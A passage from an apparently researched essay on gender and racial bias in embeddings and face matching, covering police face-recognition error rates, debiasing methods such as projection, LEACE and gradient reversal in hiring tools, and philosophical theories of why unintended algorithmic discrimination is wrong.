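Here pₐ is group a's share of the collection and p̂ₐ is its share of the top 100 results. If men made up 64% of the results and 50% of the collection, the skew would be 0.33, which comes from the shortage of women in the results. If men made up 64% of both, the skew would be zero, but a searcher would still see mostly men. A company therefore has to decide whether its results should match the collection's proportions or correct for its imbalance.

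*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) reports error rates by gender for recent models that interpret pictures. The researchers gave each model two to eight example pictures, chosen by similarity from a pool of 267 pictures of men and 267 of women. In one set of results, the gender error rate was 1.0% to 1.5% for women and 0.1% to 0.2% for men. Errors were about eight to twelve times as common for women, even though the pool was balanced. The test covers the whole model, so the embeddings may not be the cause of this gap.

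An image search that mostly shows men causes representational harm, and a system that misidentifies women more often also causes quality-of-service harm. These results come from laboratory collections. The offensive Google Photos labels that Crawford cited appeared in a deployed product, but they predate CLIP, so they are not evidence about current joint embeddings.

### Face matching

Face matching software extracts features from a photograph, usually as a vector, and compares them with those of stored photographs. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the software reports a possible match. Voice matching also compares vectors against a threshold, so it could have similar gaps between groups, but results for faces do not show how large those gaps would be.

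The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software that British police use to search their national database. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 police custody photographs, with equal numbers from each of the six groups below. It ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in the database and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not. The table gives the share of searches for people not in the database that produced a false match at three thresholds, and the share of searches for people in the database that found them at the strictest threshold.

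| Group | False matches, 0.70 | False matches, 0.80 | False matches, 0.90 | Correct matches, 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0% | 83.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0% | 90.5% |

With no threshold, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people in the database. An auditor who tested only that would have found no difference between groups. However, photographs of two different Black women, for example, often get a higher similarity score than photographs of two different white men, so a single threshold allows more false matches for some groups than for others. At a threshold of 0.90, the software made no false matches, but it missed 17% of the Black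 men who were in the database.

False matches mainly endanger people in the database, who may become suspects. They usually belong to the same group as the person in the searched photograph, so who is put at risk also depends on whom police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results as if searches followed the mix of people arrested in England and Wales. Black women would be the subject of 1% of searches but make up 9% of the top false matches at a threshold of 0.70. Asian men would be the subject of 7% of searches and make up 27% of those false matches. The calculation uses the test's balanced database, which probably differs from the real one.

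The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that police make about 25,000 searches a month of some 19 million custody photographs. It says that at the setting police use, the software finds a person who is in the database more than 99% of the time. In the laboratory's test, only thresholds of about 0.80 or lower achieved that rate, and at those thresholds the false match rates differed sharply between groups. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that forces successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects.

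The tested software was an old version, and the vendor told Biometric Update that later versions have much less bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has bought a replacement that it says police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups.

A trained operator and an investigator are supposed to check every match and look for other evidence. But Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match is only a lead. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action.

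Unequal error rates are a quality-of-service harm, and they become allocative when someone loses their liberty or access to a shop. Face matching has the clearest record of such harm in deployed systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes an American retailer whose staff confronted customers because of false matches, banned some of them, and searched an 11-year-old girl. Regulators noted higher false match rates in stores serving mainly Black and Asian communities and barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years. Most known wrongful matches and arrests have involved people who are not white, but a white grandmother in Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail after a false match.

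## Can the bias be removed from embeddings?

A developer who finds bias in an embedding can alter the finished vectors, retrain the model, rebalance its data or edit the text before embedding it. Each of these can reduce the bias, but nobody has shown that any of them removes it completely.

### Deleting the group direction

The best-known early method comes from Bolukbasi and colleagues. They compute a gender direction g, of length 1, from word pairs such as "she" and "he". The part of a word's vector w that lies along this direction is (w · g)g. For every word that ought to be neutral, they subtract that part and stretch the remainder back to length 1:

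w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / |w − (w · g)g|

The new vector is perpendicular to g, so it no longer leans towards either sex along that direction.

In the two-axis résumé example, g is (0, 1). Subtraction moves both strong résumés, at (0.96, 0.28) and (0.96, −0.28), to (0.96, 0), and it moves the weaker man's résumé from (0.80, 0.60) to (0.80, 0). Their dot products with the advert are now 0.92, 0.92 and 0.77, so the strong woman ties with the strong man and scores higher than the weaker man. The stretching step would remove the difference between the strong and weaker résumés, because it would move all three to (1, 0). Stretching does much less damage in real embeddings, which have hundreds of other axes that distinguish candidates.

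Bolukbasi and colleagues also adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both. This can erase a useful distinction, since one can "grandfather" a regulation but not "grandmother" it. They therefore offer a softer version that reduces such differences without eliminating them.

The deletion also changed some associations between neutral words. "Receptionist", "waitress" and "registered nurse" had been among the five occupations closest to "softball" on an axis from "softball" to "football". After the deletion, "infielder", "major leaguer" and "investigator" replaced them.

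### Words that still cluster by gender

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that this kind of deletion mostly hides the bias. They tested Bolukbasi and colleagues' vectors and a version of GloVe whose training pushes gender into the last entry of each vector, which users can then drop. They took the words that had leaned most towards men or women in the original vectors, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition, and checked whether the altered vectors still revealed each word's original leaning.

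| Test | Direction deleted: before → after | Last entry dropped: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Two automatic clusters match the words' original lean | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| A classifier predicts the lean of words it has not seen | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |
| Correlation between a profession's original lean and its number of male-leaning neighbours | 0.75 → 0.61 | 0.82 → 0.79 |

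Deleting the gender direction from an embedding barely changes the similarity between most pairs of words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A classifier trained on biased hiring decisions could learn to penalise some of these words and others close to them without using the gender direction.

The clustering result somewhat overstates how much stereotyping remains. The most female-leaning words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which any useful embedding would place near each other. A profession's neighbours can share its subject as well as its gender lean, as other scientific words do with "chemist". Gonen and Goldberg's main point still holds, because a developer who checks only the deleted direction will always find that the method worked.

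### Erasing everything a linear classifier can use

The next methods let a program find the directions to remove. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced Iterative Nullspace Projection, the train-and-delete procedure mentioned earlier. On GloVe vectors, removing ten directions learned this way reduced a new linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions based on hand-picked word pairs left it at 80.7%. After 35 rounds, accuracy was 49.3%, about the level of guessing, and the gender clusters had disappeared. But a small neural network, which can combine entries in more complicated ways, still predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy.

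Repeated deletion also removes useful information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection protects against linear classifiers about as well as repeated deletion does, and changes the rest of the embedding space less.

*LEACE* (2023) turned this into an exact result. It proves that no linear classifier can do better than ignoring the vector if, and only if, every group has the same average vector. It then derives the smallest change that makes the averages equal:

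r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the vectors. W whitens them, evening out their spread, and W⁺ reverses this. P keeps only the part of the whitened vector that varies with group membership. The formula converts this part back to the original space and subtracts it from the original vector.

This guarantee matters for résumé search because the dot product of a résumé's embedding with a fixed advert's embedding is a linear score. If a search ranks résumés by dot product, erasure gives women and men the same average score for every advert, at least on the data used to compute the formula. But the two groups can still have different chances of an interview. If three men score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 and three women score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, both groups average 0.5. If there is only one interview place, it goes to the man who scored 0.9.

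Later training can also bring back much of the inequality. *LEACE* tested a classifier that predicts people's occupations from BERT embeddings of their biographies. After erasure, the typical gap in recall between women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. When the researchers refitted the classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158. A supplier of erased embeddings therefore cannot promise the smaller gap to customers who train their own classifiers.

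### When the group and the job are related

Erasure can also penalise the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose that 60% of the women in a database are nurses and 20% of the men are. A useful score for a nursing advert should be higher for nurses, say by 0.5. If erasure forces all women and all men to have the same average, the scores could be as follows:

| | Nurses | Others | Group average |
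|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Men | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5 |

Female nurses now score 0.2 less than male nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that some such distortion is unavoidable. If a trait is associated with the task, a linear score that is useful for the task cannot have equal group averages both overall and among people with the same task label. When the average scores for the two task labels differ by the same amount in both groups, the penalty is that difference (here 0.5) multiplied by the difference between the shares of women and men who are nurses (0.6 − 0.2).

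The effect appeared in a test on 19,237 hospital chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Performance was measured as the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with a collapsed lung above a random image without one, where 0.5 is guessing. After standard erasure, a linear classifier's score fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and it performed worse on treated patients than on untreated ones.

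Removing only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis kept performance at 0.865. A recruitment company could similarly erase gender within each occupation, and Ravfogel and colleagues had already adapted their method in a similar way. By design, this approach leaves the link between gender and occupation in place.

Neither version protects against more flexible classifiers. When He and colleagues applied standard erasure to embeddings of celebrity photographs from four image models, a neural network still scored 0.86 to 0.90 at recovering the hidden traits. Traits such as smiling are not sensitive, but the GloVe result shows the same weakness in text.

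*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the embedding, unless developers know in detail how the data arose. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still described the problem as largely open. Two papers from 2026 have made progress. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove nonlinear information in small steps and measure how much usefulness the embedding loses at each step. They find that the loss is smaller for more capable models whose embeddings separate different kinds of information better. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves that its method would give complete protection under certain conditions, one of which is that a network can reconstruct the original embedding perfectly. Real networks may not meet that condition, so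 developers still have to test the result.

### Adversarial training and balanced data

Developers who train their own model can try to keep the trait out of its embeddings from the start. In adversarial training, one part of the network learns to predict the trait from the embedding while the rest learns to make that prediction fail. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tried this on tweets in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. Their networks predicted either the mood of a tweet's emoji or whether the tweet mentioned another user. They then trained a new classifier to recover the race, gender or age of the tweet's author from the embeddings. They had inferred the race labels from dialect and location, which made race unusually easy to predict from the text.

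Their data were balanced, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also built unbalanced sets in which, for example, 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones came from one group. The table gives the fresh classifier's accuracy.

| Task and trait | Unbalanced data | Balanced data | Balanced data and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood, race | 73.5% | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 73.8% | 71.5% | 63.1% |
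| Mention, gender | 64.0% | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.7% | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The built-in adversary's accuracy had fallen to about 50% in every case, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the bias was gone from the embeddings. On tweets not used in training, the fresh classifier did even better for mood and race, at 59.7%. Adversarial training removed some of the information, but a separate classifier was needed to measure how much remained.

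Balancing the data reduced leakage without removing it, and had a clearer effect on unequal outcomes. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a mood classifier on the same kind of tweets. The gap in recall between the two dialects was 0.45 when 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English, and 0.19 when the data was balanced. Linear erasure also cut the larger gap, to 0.15, but it lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%. On the balanced data, erasure barely changed the gap or the accuracy. Rebalancing therefore looks like the better first step when a developer controls the training data, although a company that buys a finished embedding model can rebalance only the data for its own classifier.

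Most of these methods require data on who belongs to which group, which companies often lack. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead used the short self-descriptions that people write on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The researchers removed the directions in which the embeddings of people's answers varied most with those descriptions. This sometimes reduced differences between groups more than erasure with group labels did, though it could make the system worse at predicting which answers were helpful. Developers still need some group labels to check whether the method worked.

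### Removing the signals from the text

The simplest approach is to delete names, pronouns and titles before computing the embedding, and to replace words such as "fireman" with "firefighter". *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) tested how well this works in hiring, using 24,000 synthetic profiles and nine embedding models, from GloVe to OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Each profile had a short biography and structured details such as education and experience.

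A classifier predicted gender from the original profiles with 97% to 99.5% accuracy, depending on the model. After scrubbing, accuracy fell to between 75% and 80% on a test set with equal numbers of men and women. OpenAI's larger model leaked the most information about gender, so a more capable model may be better at picking up the remaining clues. Some of those clues are probably legitimate, such as an occupation that more women than men have.

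The profiles came with three kinds of suitability score: fair, biased by gender and biased by ethnicity. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained their networks on the gender-biased score, which disadvantages women, and kept the fair one for testing. They trained on the biased score because real employers usually have only past decisions to learn from. They trained each network in an ordinary way and then with gradient reversal, the form of adversarial training that Elazar and Goldberg used.

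In gradient reversal, shared layers turn the profile into a new vector z, from which one branch predicts the suitability score and another predicts gender. Training normally changes every part of a network in whatever direction reduces the error. Here the correction from the gender branch changes sign before it reaches the shared layers, whose settings θ therefore change according to

θ ← θ − η (∂L_score/∂θ − λ ∂L_gender/∂θ)

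L_score and L_gender are the errors of the two branches, η is the step size, and λ sets the weight given to hiding gender. Training makes the gender branch better at predicting gender, while the minus sign before λ means the shared layers are adjusted to make gender harder to predict.

The table shows results averaged over the nine models. The score gap measures how much the distributions of men's and women's scores differ, and is 0 when they are identical. The sex ratio is the number of people of the less common sex in the top 100 divided by the number of the more common sex, so 1 means equal numbers. Recall is the share of the 100 best candidates by the fair score who reached the network's top 100.

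| Biographies and training | Score gap | Sex ratio | Recall, men | Recall, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary | 0.23 | 0.28 | 93% | 40% |
| Original, gradient reversal | 0.09 | 0.55 | 91% | 61% |
| Scrubbed, ordinary | 0.02 | 0.75 | 82% | 66% |
| Scrubbed, gradient reversal | 0.02 | 0.76 | 88% | 69% |

On the original biographies, gradient reversal narrowed the score gap and the recall gap for all nine models. Scrubbing alone improved equality more than gradient reversal alone. Scrubbing also lowered the recall of qualified men, but much of their earlier recall came from bias in their favor. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (2025) found in a similar test that a biased tool shortlists more qualified men simply because it shortlists more men.

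Gradient reversal did not reliably make the results fairer on scrubbed biographies. It narrowed the score gap for four models and widened it for five. It narrowed the recall gap for five models and widened it for four, including OpenAI's smaller model, where the gap grew from 9 to 25 percentage points. On average, it helped qualified candidates of both sexes but helped men more, so the average recall gap rose from about 16 points to 19. There were only about 50 qualified candidates of each sex, so one person changes recall by 2 points, and small differences between models mean little.

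The study covers only men and women, and its profiles are tidier than real résumés, which may contain more clues to gender. Scrubbing would also be harder in languages with more grammatical gender, such as French and Spanish. However, developers do not have to rely on a fixed list of words. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* identified the words that most influenced the model and removed the gendered ones, which equalised the shortlist and improved the retrieval of suitable candidates.

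### Should a developer remove true information?

Some associations are accurate but offensive or harmful. In *The Bias Dilemma* (2022), the philosopher Oisín Deery and the data scientist Katherine Bailey distinguish descriptive accuracy, which means representing the world or people's language as it is, from normative correctness, which means representing it as it ought to be. They argue that developers sometimes have to choose between the two. An accurate but biased model may spread the bias if developers leave it alone, but correcting it may destroy information that someone needs, including evidence of injustice.

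Deery and Bailey give the example of an image search for "CEO". In 2018, women led 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. A search that shows more women than that may weaken a stereotype, but it also hides a disparity that campaigners might want to point out. Deery and Bailey doubt that real search engines are accurate enough for this dilemma to arise, because commercial interests and users who manipulate the rankings also shape the results. The same doubt applies to language models if the text they are trained on leaves out marginalised people, as Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argue.

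Deery and Bailey advise controlling the effects of bias in a system's output, where developers know what the system is for. A speech recogniser has to transcribe a sexist remark faithfully so that people can hold the speaker to account, but a chatbot that gives advice should not make the same remark. Since one pretrained model can serve many applications, including some its makers never hear of, correcting the model itself might suit one application and damage another.

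They compare this approach to orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen. But a screen hides the musician's sex before the panel decides, so it is more like removing signs of sex from a résumé than correcting a shortlist. The comparison supports addressing bias in each particular use, though not necessarily by changing the output.

The dilemma also has a good answer in hiring, because a recruiter needs to know how well a particular applicant would do the job, not how an unjust world currently looks. Most programmers are men, but this is very weak evidence about a woman whose experience the recruiter can read. An embedding's gender association is even weaker evidence, because it reflects how people write about programmers rather than how well anyone programs.

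Predicting past decisions accurately can even make a tool worse. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys warn that a small error against biased scores shows only how closely a network has copied them. In their experiment, average recall of the best candidates was 67% with the original biographies and ordinary training, 74% after scrubbing, and 78% with scrubbing and gradient reversal. Removing information about gender made the shortlist fairer and more accurate. They designed the experiment so that gender had no bearing on the fair score, and most employers should assume the same about their applicants.

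The dilemma remains for other uses. A historian who studies sexism in old newspapers needs the biased associations, and a medical search may need to know a patient's sex. A supplier could therefore offer both the original embeddings and a version with such information erased, and explain what each is for.

### What a developer can achieve now

A company that builds a hiring tool can easily remove explicit signs of gender, and the results on synthetic profiles suggest that this gives the largest single improvement. If it has labels for gender and occupation, it can also make the average scores of women and men equal within each occupation. It cannot honestly promise that qualified women and men will have equal chances of reaching the shortlist, or that its embeddings contain no information about gender, since gender can still be predicted from them with 75% accuracy after the explicit signs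 are removed, which is far above chance.

The size of the remaining difference can be measured. The leakage test should compare people within the same occupation, using nonlinear classifiers that played no part in the debiasing. It needs more than one classifier because results can vary widely between them. After Ravfogel and colleagues' 35 rounds of deletion, one kind of nonlinear classifier did no better than guessing, while a neural network was right 85% of the time.

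The company should then compare the finished tool's recall for qualified women and men, and repeat the comparison whenever it changes the embedding model or retrains the classifier. A supplier can run the leakage test before selling its embeddings, but only the company that makes the shortlist can measure who is missing from it. The evidence for all these methods is much stronger for gender than for race, age or disability, so a developer that succeeds on gender still needs to test the others.

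## Does the intent of developers matter morally?

None of the hiring audits suggests that a developer wanted women or Black applicants to lose interviews. How much that matters depends on which of three questions one asks:

- Was the outcome wrong?
- Is anyone to blame for it?
- Who must repair it?

Someone can have a duty to help a person they harmed without being to blame for the harm. For example, a driver whose well-maintained brakes fail may not be to blame for hitting a pedestrian, but may still owe the pedestrian help.

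### Bias that nobody intended

In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum divided unfair bias by its source. Pre-existing bias is present in society or in the system's designers, usually before they build it. Technical bias comes from the design itself, for instance when a screen is too small to show every option. Emergent bias appears later, when people use the system in ways or places that its designers did not expect.

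Embeddings can have pre-existing, technical and emergent biases. Word2vec copies a pre-existing bias when it moves "nurse" towards "she". Contrastive training creates a technical bias if it merges a small group with a larger one that resembles it. Emergent bias can arise when a company takes a general model that works well in English and uses it to rank applicants in French.

Technical bias is the hardest case for anyone who thinks wrongdoing requires bad intentions. Some of the people who wrote the text about nurses were probably prejudiced, but a model can merge two groups' embeddings without anyone being prejudiced, since the same formula merges automobiles with trucks when automobiles are scarce in the training data.

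*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) gives an example that involves no machine learning. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then could not hire teachers fast enough. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two weeks longer than others for lessons. By Stinson's count, 6.8% of Asian and Pacific Islander people in the 2000 US census had surnames starting with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people.

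Friedman and Nissenbaum's categories overlap. Stinson mentions Street Bump, a phone app for reporting potholes that directed road repairs towards richer districts because more people there had smartphones. The bias could come from the existing inequality, the choice of technology or a mismatch with the app's users. Stinson therefore separates the question of where a bias is located from the question of who is responsible for it. The people who collected biased training data may or may not have been careless, and programmers with good intentions can still build an unfair model.

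### Can an algorithm itself be biased?

Many AI researchers attribute the problem to the data. In 2020 a program for sharpening photographs turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) discusses a broader form of this position, the neutrality thesis, which holds that tools embody no values and only their use can be judged morally. People do not usually call a hammer biased, for example.

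Fazelpour and Danks reply that developers optimise an algorithm for some measure of success, and that choosing the measure means deciding which results matter more. Stinson illustrates this with k-means, a standard method that sorts data points into k clusters by minimising the total distance between the points and their cluster centres. If k is 2 and the data contain a large, spread-out group and a small group some distance away, the method can put both centres inside the large group and treat the small one as outliers, even though nothing is wrong with the data. A different formula gives each group its own centre.

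Stinson uses "algorithm" to mean a set of rules for a particular task, which is more than pure mathematics but less than a whole product in use. Alphabetical order, for example, is unfair when it decides who waits for a teacher, though it is harmless on a list of conference guests. Correcting the data would not have helped in Toronto, because the only data to change were the children's surnames.

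Given that definition, this argument succeeds, but it does not make the algorithm responsible for anything. Maity and colleagues suggest that in contrastive training, giving small groups more weight in the formula could help to prevent a merger, so a developer who could have changed the formula cannot put all the blame on the data.

Edenberg and Wood (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, warn that companies may excuse themselves by blaming the algorithm for a decision. They worry that debates about whether AI systems can have intentions will distract from the people who build and deploy these systems. Stinson reports that Stanford Hospital's trustees blamed "the algorithm" when junior doctors who treated COVID-19 patients missed the first round of vaccinations.

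### Wrong because of disrespect

Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong, and their answers have different implications for unintended bias. Some think the wrongness depends on the discriminator's mental state. Their best argument is a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* calls "Harmless Termination". An employer fires a woman because he dislikes women. She soon finds a better-paid job and never learns his motive, and the firing doesn't affect other women's position. The firing still seems wrong, and harm cannot easily explain why.

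Eidelson (2015), in *Discrimination and Disrespect*, argues that some discrimination is wrong in itself because it fails to respect the victim as a person. Someone shows this disrespect if he gives a woman's interests less weight than other people's without justification, even if he does not hate women or think them inferior.

For Eidelson, an act counts as discrimination only if the agent thinks of the victim as having a particular trait and treats her worse because of it. An embedding bias that no one knew about would not be discrimination in this sense. He keeps the concept narrow for two reasons. If unequal effects were enough, a government that failed to raise spending on middle schools would be discriminating against every group that suffers most from poor schools. A broad definition would also draw attention away from acts of hatred and contempt, which most people regard as the central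 cases. He accepts that there may be good reasons for the law to prohibit unequal effects anyway.

The line between direct and indirect discrimination is less clear for embeddings than for most neutral rules. A minimum height rule doesn't mention sex, but a résumé's vector can contain the applicant's gender even if nobody considers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to treat decisions based on a perfect proxy for a trait as a separate category, neither direct nor indirect discrimination. In the earlier tests on synthetic profiles, the unedited profiles were close to a perfect proxy for gender, but the scrubbed ones were not.

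The philosopher T. M. Scanlon challenges theories based on motives by arguing that an agent's reasons usually determine how much praise or blame she deserves, not whether her act was permissible. For example, someone who rescues a drowning man in the hope of a reward acts permissibly, though for a poor reason. Scanlon makes an exception for discrimination, because an employer who is free to dismiss staff for many reasons does wrong by dismissing a woman for being a woman. But this exception shows only that a bad motive can make an otherwise permissible act wrong, not that an act without a bad motive is permissible.

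### Wrong because of harm

If discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does, an unintended embedding bias is as wrong as a deliberate one with the same effects. This view fits the perspective of a job applicant, who loses the same interview whether or not the bias was intended. It also avoids the need to establish what dozens of engineers were thinking.

The philosophers Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen and Richard Arneson give special weight to harm that falls on people who are already badly off. On this approach, the harm builds up over many acts that each add a little to a group's disadvantage. A common objection is that one person's contribution may be too small to make a difference. This objection has some force in the case of a single prejudiced shopkeeper, but much less in the case of a supplier whose embedding model is used by hundreds of employers.

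Harmless cases are a bigger problem. A woman whose name moves her from first place to second still gets her interview, so it is hard to find any harm. Arneson could reply that we should judge rules instead of single acts. A rule against penalising women's names would prevent a great deal of harm overall, and breaking it could be wrong even when no one suffers.

An account based on harm also requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If human recruiters would have passed over a larger number of qualified women, the biased tool may have reduced the harm. Even then, the supplier may not be justified in leaving the bias in place, because an improved tool may be available.

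### Wrong because of what the act expresses

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, and that whether it demeans them depends on social context. In an example she takes from Nelson Mandela's autobiography, South African prisons made Black prisoners wear shorts but gave long trousers to white and Asian prisoners. Boys wore shorts, so the rule treated grown men as children, even though shorts may have been more comfortable in the heat.

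Reinhardt (2024), in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, applies this account to algorithms and finds two advantages. First, it does not require the victims to feel demeaned, which matters because people often do not know that an algorithm has treated them differently. Second, it does not require anyone to intend the insult. If intent were necessary, algorithms could never discriminate wrongfully, because they have no intentions. Reinhardt adds that a system can develop demeaning patterns during training that none of its developers wanted.

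The main objection is that a social meaning may have no moral weight of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a tourist who uses a slur without knowing that it is one. If nobody was hurt and the tourist had no reason to know better, it is unclear what was wrong with using the word. If somebody was hurt, or the tourist should have known, harm or carelessness seems to explain the wrong.

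Embeddings make this objection stronger because they usually work out of sight. Anyone could see the insult in Google Photos' labels for Black people, but a recruiter who cannot tell that a name lowered a similarity score will see no insult in the score. In *Algorithmic Decision-making, Discrimination and Disrespect*, Sahlgren (2020) applies Eidelson's theory to algorithms and reaches the awkward conclusion that secret algorithmic discrimination may be morally neutral in a limited range of cases. Sahlgren responds that we can still object to the secrecy, because trust and accountability require transparency. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain what is wrong with the hidden penalty itself. The expressive account therefore works better for generated pictures and offensive labels than for rankings.

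### Wrong because it sustains an unjust structure

A fourth group of philosophers looks at the society in which the bias operates. Sophia Moreau argues that discrimination can wrong people by keeping their group in a lower social position, where they have less power and are listened to less than others. Ordinary practices that look neutral but suit the dominant group help maintain this lower position. In *Indirect Discrimination*, Moreau adds that unintentional discrimination, like deliberate discrimination, can subordinate people unfairly, limit their freedom to make their own decisions and deny them basic goods.

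Hellman explains direct discrimination by its demeaning message, but she explains indirect discrimination structurally. An employer "compounds" an earlier injustice by selecting people on a criterion that reflects it, such as schooling in a place where schools have excluded a minority. An embedding model trained on text from a period when employers excluded women from most professions can likewise compound that injustice for today's applicants.

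Stinson borrows a test for "oppressive things" from the philosophers Shen-yi Liao and Bryce Huebner. An object is oppressive if it is biased in the same direction as an oppressive system, if that system helped produce it, and if it helps keep that system going. A résumé search meets all three conditions if its embeddings were trained on sexist text and women get fewer interviews as a result. A model that favours White women over White men, as one commercial model did, arguably fails the first condition. A merger caused by the training formula may fail the second, unless oppression also explains why the group was scarce in the data.

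Under this account, an unintended bias can be unjust even if no one is identified as being at fault. The account's weakness is that many innocent acts also sustain unjust structures. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* (2025) gives the example of Taylor Swift, whose success is probably partly due to prejudices about race, sexuality and looks. Her ticket sales widen unjust inequalities, but it is implausible that she does wrong by selling tickets. The account therefore needs a further reason why supplying a biased embedding model is worse.

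One such reason is that the supplier could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that the philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and developers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably worsening its predictions for others. Swift cannot sell tickets in a way that avoids the problem, but a developer can often remove names from résumés.

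Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, concludes that theories based on harm, disrespect and social inequality all explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain ordinary direct discrimination, and that the prospects for any single theory are "bleak". When embedding bias is unintended, harm and injustice best explain why the outcome is wrong, while disrespect is more useful for judging the people involved.

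### Must everyone be able to accept the charge of bias?

*Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* also makes a more general objection. Calling an algorithm biased in a law, a guideline or a campaign amounts to demanding that somebody change it. The paper argues that people may use power to press a moral demand only if nobody could reasonably reject it. Otherwise, they are merely imposing their will. Common definitions of algorithmic bias fail this condition because they assume that inequality is bad in itself and that any contribution to injustice is wrong. Libertarians, for example, reject the first assumption.

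The paper's main example is an algorithm that detects a serious eye disease. Human graders find 90% of cases. The algorithm finds 97% of cases in one ethnic group and 100% in the others. It widens the gap between the groups, but everybody gets better care than before, so the paper concludes that activists and officials should not call it biased. If it found only 89% of cases in the first group, those patients would get less than the accepted standard of care, and no reasonable theory of justice would approve. The paper therefore proposes that an algorithm is biased against a group only if all of the following hold:

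- It is less accurate for that group than for others.
- Its use violates even the most permissive reasonable theory of justice.
- No one can reasonably deny that this happens because the algorithm's users are neglecting their responsibilities.

The objection has some force in search. If a new embedding model improves health search for everyone but helps speakers of African American English least, some reasonable people will see progress rather than bias. The objection is much weaker in hiring. The paper treats an algorithm that rejects Black applicants and accepts similarly qualified white ones as obviously biased, and argues that even libertarians should object to it. It also holds that if deliberately disadvantaging a group would be wrong in some situation, doing so inadvertently is wrong too, though the blame may differ.

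The third condition is harder to accept. It concerns the users of an algorithm, so a tool would not count as biased if its supplier hid a defect from careful users. The requirement of reasonable agreement also favours the least demanding theory of justice, as the paper acknowledges. In *Why Moral Agreement is Not Enough to Address Algorithmic Structural Bias*, Benton objects to a similar reliance on public reason, arguing that societies first need to audit their implicit moral assumptions. If most people share a prejudice, their agreement does little to expose it. The requirement also does not apply to a company that decides for itself that its model is too biased to sell, so it gives developers no reason to set themselves a lower standard.

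### Blame without intent

People can be to blame for accidents, including indirect discrimination. Moreau's essay *The Moral Seriousness of Indirect Discrimination* begins from the common belief that such discrimination is innocent because it is accidental. Stinson uses a distinction from the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which people are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk and negligent if they are unaware of a risk they should have known about.

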